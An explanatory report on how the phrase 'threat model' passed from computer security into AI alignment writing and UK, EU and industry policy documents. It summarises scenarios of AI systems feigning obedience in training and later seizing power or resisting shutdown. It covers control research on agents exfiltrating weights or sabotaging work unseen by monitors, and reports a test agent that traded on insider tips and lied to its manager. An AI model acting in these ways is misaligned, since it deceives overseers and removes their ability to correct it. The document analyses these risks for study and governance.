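# How "threat model" entered AI policy writing, and what it means there

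## The two meanings of "threat model" before governments used it

In computer security, a threat model describes a system, what in it needs protecting, and who might attack it and by what means. Engineers draw one up before they choose their defences. Around 2021, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, began using the phrase for an account of the steps by which AI could come to cause serious harm, with or without a human attacker. This report calls the older meaning the security sense and the newer one the scenario sense. The UK government began using the phrase in 2023, first in a discussion paper on frontier AI (its name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones), and officials often left it undefined.

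### The security sense

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a standard definition in its glossary entry *threat modeling*. It defines the activity as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on an entity and its defence. The entity can be anything from a single piece of data to a whole computing environment. Some engineers use the phrase more narrowly, for the attacking side alone. In *definitions?* (2019), a message to an Internet Architecture Board mailing list, one of them quotes the definition in RFC 3552, a guide for people who write Internet standards. Under that definition, a threat model describes the capabilities that defenders assume an attacker can use against a resource.

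The parts of a threat model have fairly settled names. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) defines a threat actor or adversary as the source of a threat, an asset as anything of value, and a vulnerability as a weakness that an attack exploits to reach the asset. Responses are what the defenders do about the threat, which can be nothing if they accept it knowingly. The guide is a draft from the Security Interest Group of W3C, the Web's main standards body, which has not endorsed it. The adversary also needs some description, and Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* mentions a deck of 42 cards that covers an adversary's motives, resources (skills, hardware, software) and methods, including trickery.

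A threat model also has to leave some attacks out. According to *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of the book *SSL and TLS*, designers who don't decide which attacks to ignore get stuck trying to counter all of them. For example, designers of Internet protocols commonly assume that the computers at both ends of a connection are secure, because it is nearly impossible to protect a conversation when the attacker controls one end.

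The consultant Adam Shostack reduced the procedure for threat modeling to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets them out in a fixed order: what the team is working on, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about each problem, and whether the team did the job well. NIST's draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) follows much the same order. It starts from the system and the data of interest, then selects the routes of attack, describes the controls against them, and finally analyses the whole.

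Suppose a state-backed group tries to steal the weights of a large language model. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them effectively has a copy of the model.

- System: the servers that store and run the model, the network around them, and the staff accounts that can reach them.
- Asset: the file of weights.
- Adversary: a group with a government's money and patience, which wants a frontier model without the cost of training one and without the developer's safeguards.
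- Access and means: the group starts outside the network. It can send convincing emails to engineers, buy a software flaw that nobody has yet reported, or recruit an employee.
- Vulnerability and attack: some engineers can read the whole file without a colleague's approval. The group takes over one such account and copies the file out in small pieces over several weeks.
- Defences: fewer accounts with access, a second person's approval for every copy, a cap on outgoing data, and monitoring for unusual transfers.
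- Out of scope: the team decides to trust the company that made its chips.

Each entry constrains the others. If the attacker is a lone criminal instead of a state-backed group, the model probably no longer needs to include the recruited employee or some of the more expensive defences. The team can also test much of the model by hiring people to try the attack.

The theft itself wrongs the developer. If the group then uses the model for cyberattacks, for example, that is misuse, meaning harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, count misuse as one of four areas of risk from very capable AI, along with misalignment (roughly, AI systems with goals that their makers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. Their strategy against misuse is to keep threat actors away from dangerous capabilities through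 measures that include security, access restrictions and monitoring, all of which a security engineer would recognise.

### The scenario sense

On 14 February 2021 Rohin Shah, who had recently joined DeepMind's safety team, gave an online talk on the importance of threat models for alignment. His abstract, in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, roughly defines a threat model as "a story detailing how we get from today's world" to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. Alignment researchers find it notoriously hard to decide what to work on, and a good threat model lets them judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes the story.

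Shah's slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* define the term more exactly. They divide a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build AGI (here just "powerful AI system", a deliberately vague term), and a risk model, which explains how that AGI leads to catastrophe. A story can have one without the other. The old worry about a machine that maximises some fixed quantity, and so gathers power and resources, has a risk model. Remedies follow from it, such as building a machine that does not maximise. But it has no development model, so nobody can tell how likely the maximising machine is. For large language models, Shah found a plausible development model but no risk model. Shah's own proposal has both. Neural networks that train on diverse tasks develop general skills, then something in the world changes, and the system adapts competently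 but no longer does what people want. Even so, one of the talk's key claims was that the field did not yet have compelling examples of threat models.

Less than six weeks later Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My AGI Threat Model*, offered one, and credited Shah with the call for such stories. Byrnes's development model is a particular design, a system that learns a model of the world, learns which things in it to value, and plans accordingly. The risk model is a run of six assumptions:

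1. The values that the system learns come apart from human values, at least sometimes, in a way that leads it to resist shutdown and gather power.
2. More and more groups become able to train such systems, and nobody can easily monitor or stop them.
3. No widely accepted argument shows that a safe version is impossible, so people keep trying.
4. Nobody has an easy, low-risk way to find out whether a proposed safety method works.
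5. No safer design is ready.
6. Once misaligned systems are copying and improving themselves across the internet, things may go very badly even if other people build well-behaved ones.

Byrnes expects these to lead to a series of worsening accidents over some years, then an irreversible one. A comment under the post, drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Shah edited, disagrees with details but praises the post for having both halves of Shah's definition, so the definition was already a standard of quality.

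Stories of this type are older than the label. Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, and it is now listed on *Threat Models (AI)*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment writing appears. The page was last edited in December 2024, so the listing shows how readers came to classify the story but is not evidence of what anyone called it in 2019.

By late 2022 there were enough of these stories to review. Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model Literature Review*, all members of DeepMind's safety team, summarised them one by one and listed strengths and weaknesses. One of Christiano's will serve as the counterpart to the stolen weights. It concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems that matter. In their summary, with the steps separated out, it runs as follows:

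1. A developer trains a system by searching through a huge number of possible policies for ones that score well on a training objective.
2. The search lands on a policy whose real aim is to have influence. A system with little influence gains most by doing what its overseers want, so this one scores well and passes for obedient.
3. People come to rely on such systems so heavily that they cannot easily do without them.
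4. The systems become powerful enough that obedience is no longer the best route to influence. Some visible failures follow. An AI-run company, for example, steals the money it manages.
5. In a period of strain one system does something catastrophic. That changes the conditions in which the other systems operate, and they fail in turn.
6. People cannot recover control.

The reviewers found this plausible but thin in places. It doesn't specify which systems people automate or how they go wrong, and it doesn't explain why governments would fail to keep, say, military decisions in human hands. The reviewers also saw limited evidence in 2022 that machine-learning systems develop power-seeking behaviour. Nor does it explain why training would produce the deceptive policy. Ajeya Cotra's story, in the same review, gives more detail on that last point. A single model, "Alex", learns from human feedback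 on many tasks and becomes a capable planner. It works out that it is in training and what its human evaluators look for, behaves well while they are in charge, and moves to take power when their control slips.

Joseph Carlsmith's version turns the story into arithmetic. It has six claims, and each after the first supposes that the earlier ones hold: people can afford to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems; they have strong incentives to; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; some of the unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage; the damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power; and that outcome is an existential catastrophe. If *c*₁ to *c*₆ stand for the claims, the probability of the whole is

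P(*c*₁) × P(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × … × P(*c*₆ | *c*₁, …, *c*₅),

which Carlsmith put at about 5% by 2070. The reviewers suspected that the method pulls the answer down, since few people will put any single step near 100%. Their first complaint, though, was that Carlsmith gives no development model, and so little support for the 65% on the first claim.

A threat model in this sense need not be a forecast. In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), the same DeepMind group agreed on its own story, which was close to Cotra's. The group had asked which story would most likely explain a catastrophe from misaligned AI if one happened, and treated the probability of such a catastrophe as a separate question. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the philosopher Adam Bales, takes a similar approach. It defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI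 might lead to catastrophe, and aims to show only that one such mechanism is plausible enough to deserve more study.

### What the borrowing kept and what it dropped

The alignment usage kept the order of work from security. Shostack's engineers ask what can go wrong before they ask what to do about it, and Shah wanted alignment researchers to do the same with their research projects. The development model also plays a similar role to Shostack's opening question, "What are we working on?", although an engineer can inspect the system and Byrnes had to conjecture it.

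The clearest change in meaning is therefore the loss of a bounded system. W3C says that threat modelling is always tied to the components of a specific system, while risk modelling need not be. Its example is a wedding, where it is useful to list the risks even without a diagram of the vendors and guests. Christiano's story is closer to risk modelling by that test, since it covers companies, governments and armies. However, W3C adds that the difference between threats and risks matters less than their similarity.

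AI writing also dropped the named attacker, but this is less of a break with security practice than it looks. Shostack says that the four questions apply to crossing a busy street, where nobody is attacking. W3C allows "adversary" as a name for a danger with no person behind it, reasoning that imagining a motive helps people think. In Byrnes's sixth assumption and Christiano's fourth step, the AI system itself, which the developer built and meant to rely on, is something like an attacker. In the theft, by contrast, the defenders know from the start whether the attacker is inside or outside their defenses.

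### Four questions to ask of the phrase

Comparing the two worked cases suggests four questions about any sentence that contains "threat model": who acts, by what means, through what sequence of events, and what needs protecting.

In the theft, people use stolen accounts to take a file. In the loss-of-control story, an AI system threatens people's ability to direct and correct the systems they use. It behaves well at first, then uses whatever powers people have handed over, with considerable help from those who trained it and came to depend on it. The actor can be less clear than in either example. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) describes misaligned coalitions in which humans or AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and proposes tackling them all in the same way. In Bales's story, some of the harm comes from many agents at once rather than from any particular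 one.

The two senses probably differ most clearly in whether order matters. A defender protecting the weights can list a dozen routes to the file in any order and the list is still useful, whereas Christiano's story depends on the order of its events.

If a developer writes "our threat model is a well-funded state with help from an insider", the term has its security sense, because the sentence names an actor and a means, and the reader can infer the asset. In "our threat model is an AI that behaves well until it is powerful", the term has its scenario sense, because the sentence describes how events might unfold. In "we are building threat models for AI and biological weapons", it could have either sense. The developer could be profiling the groups that might try to get dangerous help from a model, along with the safeguards against them, or tracing the chain of events from a chatbot's answer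 to an outbreak. Both readings concern misuse, so the presence of a malicious human doesn't show which sense is meant. MIT's *Week 4*, a course unit titled "Threat Models", covers both AI-enabled bioterrorism and the gradual disempowerment of humanity.

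## The record of use in UK government documents, 2023 to 2024

The UK government used "threat model" very little in its early writing on frontier AI. The phrase, counting "threat modelling", appears three times in total across two government publications and three from its AI Safety Institute (AISI), dated from October 2023 to roughly the end of 2024. Two uses have the scenario sense, one has the security sense, and none comes with a definition. The government's cyber-security guidance for AI used the phrase more often, in the security sense. Someone who read widely in UK documents of the time would therefore have met the older security sense more often than the newer scenario sense.

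### The October 2023 papers

The UK government prepared several papers for the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. One of them, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), was a discussion paper on what general-purpose models could do and what might go wrong. It groups the risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The phrase "threat model" occurs once, under loss of control, after the paper describes AI systems that act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The paper states that "This threat model is controversial" and explains that experts disagree about how likely it is, and that those who think it likely disagree about when it would happen.

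"This" refers to a course of events, so the phrase has the scenario sense, which also fits the rest of the passage. The drafters reason that an AI system could reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and able to overcome countermeasures. A person, such as a terrorist or someone who regards AI as humanity's natural successor, could give the system a harmful objective, or the system could acquire goals that nobody intended. It could then succeed by manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, or spreading copies of itself. The drafters saw early signs of relevant abilities in the models of 2023 but judged these abilities too weak to pose a significant risk. When they return to researchers' disagreement, they call the same thing a "scenario".

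The passage also outlines most of what Shah asked of a threat model. Earlier chapters on computing power, data and algorithms serve as the development model. They explain how people might build highly capable agents and report that many researchers doubt this will happen within twenty years. The loss-of-control chapter is the risk model. In its account, people hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheap or effective. This makes it easier for a system with harmful tendencies to take more control, and the result could be catastrophic if that system has power over areas such as the military or finance.

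The glossary's 29 entries include "prompt" and "heuristic" but not "threat model". The preceding chapter, on misuse, uses "threat actors" in the ordinary security sense, for people who might attack computer systems with AI's help. A reader from computer security who had just read that chapter could reasonably have expected a threat model to be about those people.

The quotation above comes from the PDF, whose cover is dated October 2023, because the web version, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, is marked as updated on 28 April 2025. The PDF now online may be a later upload, but its references stop in 2023 and list several works as forthcoming, which fits the cover date. The UK government attached a notice that the paper was not a statement of policy, so this one sentence is weak evidence that the government had adopted the term.

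The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, is a menu of nine kinds of safety practice for companies that build frontier AI. It too uses the term once, in the chapter on security controls, which recommends that developers test how well their models withstand attacks such as corrupted training data or theft of the model, "based on priorities derived from threat modelling". This is the security sense, in which a developer works out which attacks matter most and tests for those first. The same chapter tells developers to "Model the threats to your system" so that they understand what would follow if someone misused the model or it behaved unexpectedly. This advice is slightly broader than defence against attack, because a model can behave unexpectedly without an attacker, but it still concerns one developer's system and the people around it.

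The document does not use the scenario sense even where it would fit. It asks companies to check whether a model could copy itself to other computers and run there, which is close to the risk in the discussion paper of AI systems escaping control, but it lists this under "controllability issues". It also uses the terms "worst-case misuse scenarios" and "risk thresholds", which are levels of risk that a company decides in advance not to exceed without extra safeguards. The list of seven key terms at the front does not include "threat modelling". The government had therefore published the phrase once in each sense within a single month, without explaining either sense.

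### AISI's publications

The government launched AISI at the November summit to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024, does not contain the phrase "threat model". It describes how AISI measures whether a model helps "bad actors" to do harm, compared with an internet search. It also reports two demonstrations that bear on loss of control. In one, an AI agent planned a scam to steal a student volunteer's login details, researched the student and drafted the email, but could not complete the scam. In the other, a simulated trading agent bought shares on an insider tip 70% of the time, and often lied about it when its manager asked. An alignment researcher might well have used either to illustrate a threat model. AISI wrote of "risks" and, where it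 discussed safeguards, of "diverse threats".

AISI also changes another term in the same document. It describes the discussion paper as setting out three areas of risk: misuse, societal impacts and "autonomous systems". The discussion paper called the third "loss of control", and "threat model" had appeared under that heading. AISI continued to use "loss of control" elsewhere, but no longer as the name of this area of work.

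The phrase appears again in *Safety cases at AISI*, a post setting out AISI's plans for research on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI wanted to sketch such arguments for models more advanced than any that existed. Among its partners it lists Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for work on "AI control and associated threat models". The post is undated, but it discusses what to expect of sketches "in 2024".

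This use is harder to classify than the others. The research plan concerns loss of control and autonomy, and AISI lists among its open questions whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to keep them safe. The threat is therefore probably the AI system itself, which puts the phrase closer to the scenario sense. But the sentence gives no means or sequence of events, so a security engineer could also read the phrase as a set of assumptions about an attacker that is a machine.

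### Risk modelling, the institute's own term

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* never uses "threat model", even though it covers the subject at more length than any of the other four. It calls the method "risk modelling" and refers to "pathways to harm". This post is also undated, but AISI probably wrote it in the second half of 2024, because it mentions the Seoul summit of May 2024 as past and looks back on AISI's "first year".

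The method answers a practical difficulty. A test may show that a model writes good code, but the score alone does not tell anyone how much danger the model adds. AISI describes a way to connect the two:

1. Choose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, with some preference for those, such as national security, where a government knows things that others do not.
2. Map the pathways by which an ability could lead to harm in the world, for example from skill at coding to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
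3. Identify capability thresholds along those pathways. A capability threshold is a specific ability that signals potentially severe risk, that testers can test for, and that should trigger some action. It might be an ability that removes a barrier which now stops malicious people.
4. Attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it.

AISI had only begun the second and third steps, and described the fourth as a longer-term aim. It said the work is difficult because general-purpose systems have so many uses that it is hard to foresee all the risks, and because some of what determines the risk lies outside the system. It added that detailed models require sensitive information about paths to harm and "threat actors".

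The choice of pathway affects how AISI runs its tests. If the risk model concerns an inexperienced attacker, testers should write prompts as a novice would, perhaps by copying them from recorded sessions with real novices. If it concerns a motivated group with ample resources, they should try harder to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by training it further. AISI had found that a model's performance could differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence of how much the model could help in another. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to cause a mass-casualty attack, so testers need harmless substitute tasks and evidence from specialists that the substitutes are good ones.

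A risk model of this kind can cover all four questions from the previous section: it includes an actor with a certain level of skill, a means, a sequence of steps, and something to protect. It combines the attacker's skill and resources, from the security side, with the chain of events, from the scenario side. A count of the words "threat model" would miss it, so the count is a poor guide to whether officials were thinking in this way.

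AISI's "risk model" resembles the half of Shah's threat model also called a "risk model", since it describes what harm could follow from abilities that testers can measure. But AISI doesn't refer to Shah, and the term is so common that the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection.

### The same phrase in UK cyber guidance

In November 2023, a few weeks after the discussion paper, the government's cyber security authority, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with its US counterpart and agencies from many other countries. The guidelines place threat modelling in secure design, the first of four stages. They tell providers of AI systems to consider "your threat model and associated security mitigations" along with factors such as performance and user experience. The threat model should also inform the choice of AI model.

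The word "your" shows how this usage differs from the discussion paper's. For the NCSC, a threat model belongs to an organisation and describes its system, including how attractive its data would be to an attacker. The model can be incomplete or out of date, but it would be odd to call it "controversial" or to say that experts disagree about its timeframe, because it isn't a prediction about the world.

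The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, continues this usage. According to the government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology based the code on the NCSC's guidelines. The department was therefore using "threat modelling" for its security code while AISI, which is part of the department, was mostly writing "risk modelling".

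The phrase occurs four times in the code, once as a verb. Under the code's third principle, threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Developers and operators must also carry it out when a new or changed setting creates a security risk. In the glossary, the UK government defines threat modelling, which the 2023 papers left undefined, as finding the security threats that a system might face, and dealing with them, while people are still designing and building it. This definition came fifteen months after the discussion paper and does not fit that paper's sentence.

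### How the phrase may have reached the drafters

The security sense has a fairly clear route into these documents. "Model the threats to your system" is a heading in the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* and in its guidelines, and the same words open the advice in *Emerging processes*. The guidelines and *Emerging processes* then give nearly the same advice, down to the list of those a failure might affect: the system, its users, the organisation and wider society. *Emerging processes* also repeatedly refers readers to NCSC guidance. Its passage on modelling threats very probably came from the NCSC or from a shared draft.

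No such match exists for the scenario sense, and the evidence is circumstantial, some of it in the discussion paper's footnotes. On the pages around the phrase, the UK government cites Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, work by Richard Ngo and colleagues on the alignment problem, and a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues on systems that learn the wrong goal. Slightly earlier, it links to Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Whoever compiled these notes knew the literature in which "threat model" had gained its newer meaning, and the DeepMind team had reviewed the scenarios in two of these works as "threat models".

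However, the sentence that uses the phrase has no footnote, and none of the paper's 279 notes cites a work with "threat model" in its title. The notes don't cite Shah's talk, Byrnes's post or the DeepMind review. Two notes cover the other side of the argument by citing Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wanted attention on the harms that AI already causes.

The review panel was similarly mixed. Its eight members included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who had warned publicly about catastrophic loss of control. They also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose work cited in the footnotes concerns bias and the reliability of methods for explaining models. Alexander Babuta, another member, worked on technology and national security, where people use "threat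 model" independently of alignment research. The government states that the panel only provided comments, and it does not record who commented on what.

AISI's partners, of which it had 22 by February 2024, provide a third kind of evidence. It named METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which all study dangerous behaviour by AI systems, but also Trail of Bits, a cyber-security company that broke an attack into tasks for AISI's tests. The best clue is in the safety-cases post, where AISI uses the phrase in describing its project with Redwood. The phrase could easily be Redwood's own name for the work.

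This evidence shows that officials were in contact with alignment researchers, but not who chose the phrase "threat model", and such contact is a poor predictor of where the phrase appears. The Alignment Research Center and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, contributed to *Emerging processes*, but the UK government used the phrase there only in its security sense. AISI worked with METR, Apollo and Redwood on the demonstrations it described in February 2024 and did not use the phrase at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the NCSC's guidelines, in which a threat model is something a system's provider draws up against attackers.

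Early drafts, reviewers' comments or a drafter's own account might answer the question. There are only two scenario uses, and the habits of one or two writers would be enough to explain both.

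## How official texts mix the meanings or choose another term

The renamed AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. It contains "threat model" or "threat modelling" nine times, compared with three times across the five documents from 2023 and 2024. It also contains "risk model" or "risk modelling", AISI's usual term in 2024, five times, but defines neither term. Other organisations defined their terms in 2025 but did not agree. Some used "threat model" to mean a pathway to harm, while the EU's code of practice avoided the phrase because security engineers already had a meaning for it.

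### The research agenda of May 2025

AISI organised the agenda by research team. Four of the nine uses of "threat model" are in the chapter on criminal misuse, and five other chapters have one each. The table lists one use from each of these six chapters and applies the four questions from the first section to each.

| Chapter | Wording | Who acts | By what means | Through what sequence | What needs protecting |
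|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse | "threat models that map plausible scenarios" | Criminals | Technical help from a frontier model | Scenarios, which AISI does not publish | UK citizens |
| Autonomous systems | "threat models related to loss of control at AI labs" | An AI system | Getting past a company's controls | Not given | People's control over AI systems |
| Societal resilience | "a data-point for our threat modelling" | Often nobody in particular | Ordinary, widespread use of AI | Gradual change | Jobs, markets, health, infrastructure |
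| Human influence | "other AISI threat models" | Cyber attackers | Manipulating people with AI | One part of a cyber-attack | The people deceived and their systems |
| Safeguards | "inform our threat modelling" | People trying to get round a model's refusals | Prompts, written alone or in groups | Not given | The safeguards, and those whom misuse would harm |
| Control | "core threat models" | An AI agent working inside a developer | Theft, unauthorised deployment, sabotage | Harmful work hidden behind a legitimate task | Model weights, secrets, safety research |

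The criminal misuse team combines both senses in one sentence. AISI works with the Home Office and law enforcement to develop "threat models that map plausible scenarios" in which "threat actors" turn to frontier AI for help with crime. "Threat actors" is security vocabulary, and the plausible scenario is what Shah asked for. But the AI system, which was the thing to defend in the theft of model weights, is now the criminal's tool, and the people who need protection may never have used it.

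AISI is looking for scenarios in which a model helps criminals significantly more than the internet or the dark web already does. For its worked example, AISI and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. AISI reworded the requests to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures whether a model agrees to help, but not whether the help would make a crime more likely to succeed. AISI acknowledges this limitation and plans to compare models with people who use internet search.

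The autonomous systems team treats the AI system as the attacker. It wants threat models of loss of control inside AI companies to find and rank "specific vulnerabilities", and expects to diagram the companies' present and future controls to do so. Its threat models therefore describe a bounded system, as alignment researchers' had stopped doing. Here that system is one developer's monitoring and restrictions. The team also borrows fault tree analysis from a third field, safety engineering. Nuclear and aviation engineers use this method to work back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The method doesn't require an attacker, so a "vulnerability" here could be a gap that a hostile AI system would exploit or a control that might break on its own.

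The control team's usage is the closest to ordinary security practice. The team works on monitoring and restricting AI systems whose goals nobody can guarantee. It lists four "core threat models": an AI agent copies out model weights, copies out secrets, runs unauthorised deployments inside the company, or sabotages safety research. The first is the theft described in the first section, but with the AI agent as the thief. To test the defences, researchers give an agent a legitimate main task and a harmful side task, and see whether it can complete the side task without being caught. AISI also plans to study which lessons from traditional security, "targeted at human threats", apply to AI agents, so the team is borrowing from security deliberately.

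"Risk model" has much the same meaning as "threat model". The criminal misuse team plans to keep its threat models up to date, extend its threat modelling to images, audio and video to find "emerging paths to harm", and "Decompose risk models into load bearing activities" to find the steps where an AI system's help matters most. The third aim makes most sense if the risk models are the threat models of the first two. The autonomous systems team uses "risk model" for an AI system that replicates itself across the internet, and has built 50 tasks to test the skills this would take. One task tests whether a system can copy out a model's weights while doing legitimate work, unnoticed by an AI judge. Another team calls this act a threat model.

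AISI also uses "risk modelling" for harm that involves an attacker. Its safeguards team applies the term to "different attacker archetypes", which is about as close to the security sense as anything in the agenda. The same team is studying how people's background, training and collaboration affect their ability to get round a model's refusals, and expects the results to inform its "threat modelling". Swapping the two terms in these sentences would not change the team's plans.

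The societal resilience team uses the phrase most broadly. It tracks harms such as overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, and disruption from labour market changes. Some of these need neither an attacker nor a misbehaving system. For example, an employer who replaces clerks with software acts deliberately but isn't attacking them. AISI expects the evidence to reveal new risks and so provide "a data-point for our threat modelling". However, "our" may refer to the whole institute, and the data might serve another team's work on, for example, fraud, so the sentence is only moderate evidence that AISI builds threat models of unemployment. If it does, "threat" has its everyday meaning, as in the same team's phrase "threats to economic stability".

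The cyber misuse team writes "risk scenarios" and uses neither term, although "threat model" came from its own field. The chapters may simply have had different authors. The team may instead have avoided "threat model" because partners such as the NCSC use the phrase for something else, but the safeguards team also works closely with the NCSC and uses it.

### A heading for dangerous capabilities

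METR, one of AISI's partners, used the phrase in another sense. In August 2024 it began publishing comparisons of AI companies' policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The November 2024 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first element it found in all three policies was "Covered Threat Models", which it explained as the thresholds at which particular AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In the scenario sense, a threat model is the reasoning that leads to such a threshold. For example, METR's list includes "Automated AI research and development", which names something a model might do but doesn't explain how harm would follow.

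METR's March 2025 edition, which covers twelve companies, puts the same element under the heading "Capability Thresholds", with almost the same explanation. METR also says its original report noted the companies' use of "capability thresholds". That sentence closely follows one in the 2024 summary, which used the term "covered threat models" instead. METR introduces the list as the components it had identified before, and gives no reason there for the new name.

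METR's tables suggest why it may have dropped "threat models" from its heading for capability thresholds. It found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A second table, still called "Covered threat models", has an entry for all twelve, and Naver's is loss of control and misuse. Under the old heading, METR would have had to report that Naver's policy both had covered threat models and lacked them. The problem could not arise in 2024, because all three policies had both capability thresholds and covered threat models. This explanation is inferred from the tables, and METR may just have preferred the plainer name.

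The 2025 editions also define threat models, as "plausible pathways through which frontier systems may result in catastrophic harm". This is the scenario sense, and METR explains that these pathways give companies the context they need to set thresholds. But the editions also use the term more loosely. Many entries in the table of covered threat models are topics, such as "Cyber" or "Persuasion", and Cohere's entries include outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. After its list of the most common threat models, METR lists "Other capabilities" that some companies test for, as if the first list were also of capabilities. METR's December 2025 edition keeps the definition, the table and both lists.

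That edition also quotes the companies' policies, which vary as much as METR's headings did. For each category of risk it tracks, OpenAI maintains a threat model that identifies the severe harms that could arise and sets the matching capability thresholds. An internal group approves it. As with the NCSC's threat model, an organisation draws it up and keeps it current, but it covers harm in the wider world instead of attacks on the organisation's system. Magic, which makes coding models, names "at least four threat models of concern", among them cyberoffense and autonomous replication. These are labels for areas of capability, although Magic also describes each one and commits to developing detailed tests for it.

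Meta uses the term "threat scenarios", and these answer the four questions better than many of what others call threat models. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical and biological procedures, which contributes to the spread of known weapons. Meta sets its thresholds by how much a model would help bring about such a scenario. Google DeepMind, where Shah worked on the 2021 definition, analyses the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Shah would probably have called such a path a risk model.

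### Official definitions and substitutes

Two definitions from early 2025 use nearly the same words for different activities, and they mean different things by "security". The UK government's January cyber-security code defines threat modelling as a way to find and address potential security threats to a system. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published in April by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as "identifying, analyzing, and quantifying potential security threats". The UK code covers attacks on an AI system, while the Forum is mainly concerned with public safety and national security, including the danger that a model will help someone make weapons.

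The Frontier Model Forum uses a separate term, "threat scenarios", for descriptions of how a threat might materialise and cause severe harm. In its account, developers first choose broad areas of risk, then work out scenarios with specialists, and then design tests for those scenarios. If the specialists think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers can check whether a model makes up for that lack, which the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. In a more demanding test, called a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps in order, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

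Writing from the security field, Microsoft extends the term "threat model" to cover accidental failures as well as attacks. It describes threat modelling for AI systems as a way to prepare for "real-world failures or adversarial exploits", and argues that the traditional method needs to change because the same input to a generative system can produce different outputs. The EU's drafters, by contrast, kept the phrase out of their own method.

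The European Commission released its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary to the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "systemic risk modelling" as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. It adds that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling", but that the code uses "risk modelling" "because the term 'threat modelling' has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". No other official text discussed here explains its choice of term in this way.

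The EU text still includes much of what a security threat model contains. It defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cyber-security professionals. The group spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and has its own infrastructure for attacks but no existing access to the target. This is an adversary profile like those described in the first section, and it is more precise than anything in AISI's agenda. "Insider threats" include disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but also AI models that copy out their own weights, so the text doesn't divide its terms by whether the attacker is human. It classes the wider course of events in which people lose the ability to direct or shut down a model as a systemic risk.

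This wording has a small immediate audience, since the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under the systemic-risk rules, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its influence could be wider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate the practices that will shape expectations worldwide. Some alignment writers already use the EU's term. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* (Jan and Charbel, 2025) argues that current methods have severe flaws and urges more people in AI safety to work on them. But that essay is about the code, so it would naturally use the code's vocabulary, and METR's December edition discusses the same code and still writes "threat models".

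"Threat modelling" remained in official use in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was led by Yoshua Bengio, with guidance from more than 100 experts and a secretariat inside AISI. Its list of practices for managing risk, quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, includes "threat modeling to identify vulnerabilities". The word "vulnerabilities" suggests the security sense, as it did in AISI's agenda, but doesn't settle the matter, because the report's chapter on resilience also describes the vulnerability of whole societies to shocks. That chapter recommends analysing a foreseen harm and "the pathways by which it may occur" before choosing a remedy. The EU calls this task risk modelling, but the passage gives it no special name.

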